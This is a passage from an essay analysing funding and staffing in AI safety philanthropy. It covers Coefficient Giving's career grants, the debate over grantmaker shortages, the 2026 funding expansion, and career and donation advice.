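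Under the programme's later name, Open Philanthropy reported $6,725,013 in funding for 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* lists $7,486,651 for 2022 to 2025, as of June 2025. Both figures cover 2022 to 2024, so adding them would count most of the money twice. They may also include the 2022 early-career round, in which case all other funding through 2024 came to less than $2 million.

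Even without that complication, the programme is small. It spent roughly $2.2 million a year from 2022 to 2024, less than the $2.7 million Open Philanthropy recommended to 80,000 Hours in 2025 for marketing and advertising alone. Neither total comes with a number of recipients, so the cost per person is unknown.

### What happened to recipients

Bryce Cai studied chemistry and mathematics and in 2021 co-founded a startup that helped biologists run computational tools without programming. After health problems in 2023, he reconsidered his career and chose AI safety, partly because of 80,000 Hours. The grant paid his living costs for a planned three to six months while he worked through introductory projects in areas such as interpretability.

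He soon dropped that plan because SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship. There he built tests of how well AI agents can use biological software to design proteins, and the internship became a full-time job. AI companies and governments now use evaluations and safeguards that he contributes to.

Cai estimated, plausibly, that without the grant his move would have taken several months longer. If the delay would have been four months, for example, the grant added about four months to his work in the field, and Coefficient Giving shouldn't take credit for his whole career. The grant could still be worth the money if those months were productive.

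The grants may have had a larger effect on other recipients. Alexandra Souly left a software job at Microsoft, used a grant for a master's degree in machine learning, and later joined the UK AI Security Institute, which appears on Karnofsky's 2024 list under its earlier name. Cecil Abungu, a constitutional lawyer, received one grant for a year of AI governance research and another for a PhD at Cambridge. He said that without the second grant he would probably have had to do other work to pay for the PhD.

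Coefficient Giving presents four recipients, presumably chosen because their moves had gone well, so they can't show what the programme achieves on average. If Coefficient Giving had funded 100 people, it could have found four good stories whether 80 of them ended up in useful jobs or only eight. Some of the successful ones would also have got there without help, as Cai expected to.

A better test would be to survey applicants a few years later and compare the jobs of those who narrowly won a grant with the jobs of those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar in ability and motivation, so a large difference in their careers would probably come from the money. Coefficient Giving has the applications it would need, but neither it nor Open Philanthropy appears to have published any follow-up of applicants. Coefficient Giving has tried to measure something similar in a separate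 careers programme, where it assessed career advisers and fellowships in countries such as Sweden and Poland by how many high-impact career changes they could bring about for the money.

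## Whether AI safety lacks people or money

A research group is limited more by people than by money if it would gain more from another suitable researcher, paid from its existing budget, than from a donation equal to that researcher's cost, say $200,000 a year. It is limited more by money if good applicants are already waiting and it would use the donation to hire one.

The answer depends on which people and whose money. Open Philanthropy's staff have complained at various times of four different shortages:

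- projects good enough to fund
- founders and senior staff who can start and run such projects
- grantmakers, the people at a funder who find, assess and recommend grants
- money from donors other than Good Ventures

Few new graduates can do much about any of these, which is worth remembering when a funder announces that the field needs people.

### From too few projects to too few staff

In 2016 Open Philanthropy bet more on AI than on its other causes, but it wasn't sure it would find any very large funding opportunities that year. Daniel Dewey, who led its early technical safety grants, treated growing the field as the working strategy. In *Potential risks from advanced AI*, he admitted that this might be the wrong strategy, but thought it at least gave staff something to measure.

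By October 2023, Ajeya Cotra, who then ran Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants, was saying that the programme had too few staff. She estimated that the grants had totalled about $25 million in the previous year and thought that more staff could fairly easily double that. The programme's three earlier grantmakers had left for other roles in 2021. Cotra started in late 2022 and spent her first months helping researchers who had lost funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. She put off open calls for proposals because she wouldn't have had time to handle the applications.

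Cotra also said that $25 million was considerably more than the programme had given in any of the several previous years, when it had more staff. The number of grantmakers therefore wasn't the only thing that determined how much it gave.

People trying to enter the field noticed the gap. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Ozzie Gooen complained of "very mixed messages" from Open Philanthropy, which seemed to support recruitment into AI safety more than the technical work itself. Another commenter in the thread said that hundreds of people were going through training programmes with little funding available afterwards, and thought this was wasteful and unethical.

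Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, replied that difficulty hiring grantmakers had held the programme back for a year or two. He added that when staff looked for the opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. Both sides could be right, because a newly trained researcher still needs a good plan, and usually an employer or supervisor, before there is a project to fund. In 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a $40 million call for technical safety proposals.

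### Short of both in 2025

In 2025, Open Philanthropy described shortages of both people and money in one series of essays. Berger and Oehlsen wrote of a "severe talent and infrastructure bottleneck", since AI safety had far fewer researchers than the tens of thousands who work on climate science. The next essay, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published on 2 October under the name Open Philanthropy, called efforts to reduce the risks "profoundly underfunded".

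The two claims are compatible because one donor's dollar can't always replace another's. Open Philanthropy estimated that it could typically offer outside donors giving opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the grants Good Ventures would add if it spent slightly more on AI safety.

Open Philanthropy gave four reasons. Good Ventures chooses not to fund some promising work, such as AI policy work by certain conservative groups. Policy groups also need donors who suit their politics and location, so a group working in Brussels benefits from recognisably European donors. A single dominant funder has blind spots, and Open Philanthropy admitted it had been slow to expand its technical grants. Finally, it thought the whole field had too little money, with philanthropists giving roughly 20 times as much to climate change.

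The need for a mix of donors explains the estimate better than a general lack of money does. Many of Open Philanthropy's best grantees want only a minority of their income from any one source, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to add about a dollar of its own. A general lack of money can't explain the estimate, because it would make Good Ventures' dollars more valuable too.

A figure like 3 could arise as follows. Suppose a policy group does 2 units of good per dollar, and Good Ventures' marginal grants do 1. An outside donor gives the group $100,000, and Good Ventures adds $100,000 that it would otherwise have spent on marginal grants. The group does 400,000 units of good with the $200,000, but Good Ventures' share would have done 100,000 units elsewhere. The outside donor has therefore added 300,000 units, or 3 for each dollar they gave.

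At that rate, $200,000 from an outside donor does as much good as $600,000 from Good Ventures. A researcher who costs $200,000 might be worth more than $200,000 of Good Ventures' money but less than $600,000 of it. In that case, Good Ventures is limited more by people, while everyone else is limited more by money. But Open Philanthropy published no calculation behind its range, and it was asking wealthy people to become donors at the time, so I have more confidence in its claim that outside dollars do more good than in its estimate of the difference.

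### The case for becoming a grantmaker

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (13 May 2026), Muehlhauser wrote that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He said that without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

Much of Muehlhauser's case rests on active grantmaking, which means identifying a missing project and recruiting a founder for it instead of waiting for applications. For example, he wanted more specialised outside auditors and someone to start a credible scorecard of AI companies. Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing an old grant. He agreed that founders were scarce too, but thought grantmakers could find more if they spent longer looking.

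80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026) also recommends the job, and gives an example of why speed matters. Coefficient Giving gave seed money to two researchers leaving a major AI company to start an organisation. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker there, thought the grant probably wouldn't have happened with fewer staff, because both researchers had other offers. The review discloses that its author used to work at Coefficient Giving, which also funds 80,000 Hours.

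The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that the money had to go unspent. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, he named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people, sometimes including him, for a month or two to direct millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this approach works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

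Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from donors other than Coefficient Giving, and that money is scarcer. Its extra spending may do some good but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, or its grant renewal may be delayed until a grantmaker is available. Only the last reason involves a shortage of grantmakers. His better answer was that new staff would probably spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund hardly does.

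Marcus Abramovitch calculated that, with about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 full-time grantmakers, there were only 28 workers per grantmaker, or about three organisations of average size. Many of those workers were at companies or in government and needed no grants.

A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as "cb" answered that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the relevant number was how many people could work in the field if funded. Abramovitch wasn't convinced, and argued that if money is plentiful and good projects are rare, perhaps some grantmakers should run projects instead. His suggestion is fair, but his ratio leaves out the time grantmakers spend on proposals they reject, so it can't show that there are enough grantmakers.

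Aaron Scher thought Coefficient Giving had plenty of money but too few strong applicants. In that situation, more grantmakers help only if active grantmaking works, and he had seen no evidence that justified confidence in it. Muehlhauser's post mentions "strong success" without giving results. The reply to Scher came from another reader, who suggested a few possible successes but agreed that the evidence was unclear.

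In one encouraging case described by 80,000 Hours, Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient Giving, persuaded a policy research institute to start a fellowship it had previously only considered. But to answer Scher, Coefficient Giving would need to publish a list of the projects it set out to create, including those that failed or never found a founder.

### Money moved and good done

The $30 million a grantmaker gives away is also a poor measure of what they achieve. Suppose that without the new hire, colleagues would have given away $10 million of it on time and the other $20 million a year late. If a year's delay makes money 20% less useful, the grantmaker has added as much as a $4 million donation would, which is still far more than their salary.

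The true figure could be higher if the grantmaker creates an excellent organisation that nobody else would have started. It could be lower if the founder leaves equally good work to run it, a worry the commenter Buhl raised from experience helping to start new projects. A grant can also do harm. AI safety grantmakers mostly judge these questions by rules of thumb, gut feeling and talking to colleagues, according to 80,000 Hours, so outsiders have little they can check.

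### Many applicants, few hires

Muehlhauser had extended the deadline for his hiring round because too few people had applied. In June a rejected applicant posted what they said was Coefficient Giving's rejection email, which gave the number of applicants as over 1,500. The round covered biosecurity as well as AI. Even if it led to 30 hires, 98% of applicants would have been turned away.

Muehlhauser said that Coefficient Giving often ends a round with fewer hires than it planned because it won't hire below a high standard, partly to protect its managers' time. Commenters reasonably asked why it didn't hire more managers. He also said that some generalist jobs suit people straight out of university and named four of his own hires as examples, though another commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

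Research is similarly competitive. Many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and the programmes together expected to have 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, which is more than Abramovitch's estimate for the whole field. Yet some fellowships leave places unfilled, and research organisations struggle to find senior staff who can supervise the graduates.

So a funder can badly need staff while a capable applicant has almost no chance of a job. One more applicant on top of 1,500 doesn't relieve a shortage of people who meet the standard. Funders could avoid some bad feeling by saying more precisely what kind of people they need.

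### The 2026 expansion and Project Tailwind

In September 2026, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grants reported in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that the organisation had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. 80,000 Hours puts the 2025 figure at over $400 million, possibly because it counts more programmes.

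In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Muehlhauser's hiring round had closed only in late May, so new recruits can't account for much of the increase. Coefficient Giving had shortened its investigations, cut the usual approval to one person besides the lead grantmaker, and started making much bigger grants, including $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution. Slow procedures seem to have been part of the reason it was short of grantmakers.

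Coefficient Giving still described staff time as its main limit. It also said there were more promising projects than people to work on them. It acknowledged that the sums were only a proxy for impact.

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, the call for founders, in the same update. On the project's page, it calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress" and says it will pay a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. It is also recruiting talent scouts and holding pitch days. In the update, it singles out staff at leading AI companies as people who could do more good by starting something of their own.

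This is a large change from 2023, when Cotra warned that new organisations faced a higher bar than other applicants and that their founders, especially young ones, often ran into complications. Coefficient Giving now has more money, but founders still face those complications, and the funder still expects to reject many good proposals.

### What each shortage means for a career

The shortage of senior staff is mostly bad for junior researchers, because it limits how many of them can get supervision. People who can already lead a project are in a much better position, as are good managers, who can help several researchers at once without being outstanding researchers themselves. Money is less of an obstacle for both groups, because Coefficient Giving has encouraged its strongest grantees to budget for higher salaries and more computing power.

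Policy workers should look more closely at where an employer's money comes from. A think tank that relies on one donor may struggle to win politicians' trust, however good its staff are. There is some demand for experienced political operators and for people with both technical and policy knowledge, but there is little public evidence on hiring in governance.

The invitation is clearest for potential founders, particularly those who have run something before and have a project in mind that nobody else is doing. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman only 12 days after a first conversation, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, so most founders should expect a slower answer. They should also compare their plan with joining an existing group, because a project can be easy to fund without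 being worth several years of their lives.

Earning to give is harder to judge. Karnofsky had doubts about it in 2021, and in 2023 he remarked on the lack of obvious places to donate. The 2025 essay made a stronger case for it. A software engineer who gives $50,000 a year can't noticeably change a $1 billion budget, but they might help a policy group that needs a broader set of donors. Open Philanthropy offered its advice and matching opportunities to people giving at least $250,000 a year, so the engineer would have to find such a group alone or through a fund.

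However, much more money may be coming. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported Berger's projection that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. One percent of that would be $400 million, more than Coefficient Giving's AI safety total for 2025. Anthropic has since gone public. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, it has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

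On 30 November, Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, wrote that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures were giving faster partly because they expected a large increase in money from other funders. The announcement concerned global health, but in September Coefficient Giving had given a similar reason for its AI expansion.

If the new donors fund AI safety generously, an engineer's $50,000 will matter less. But their wealth depends on AI companies, so relying on it could compromise the independence of groups that investigate those companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how safety funding would fare if the companies lost 80% of their value, and suspected that Moskovitz's fortune was heavily exposed too. One person Chen consulted replied that money might also be worth much less in that case, presumably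 because a crash could mean slower progress in AI. Even so, groups that can't take money from the AI companies they investigate would benefit from donors who earn their income elsewhere, such as at a bank.
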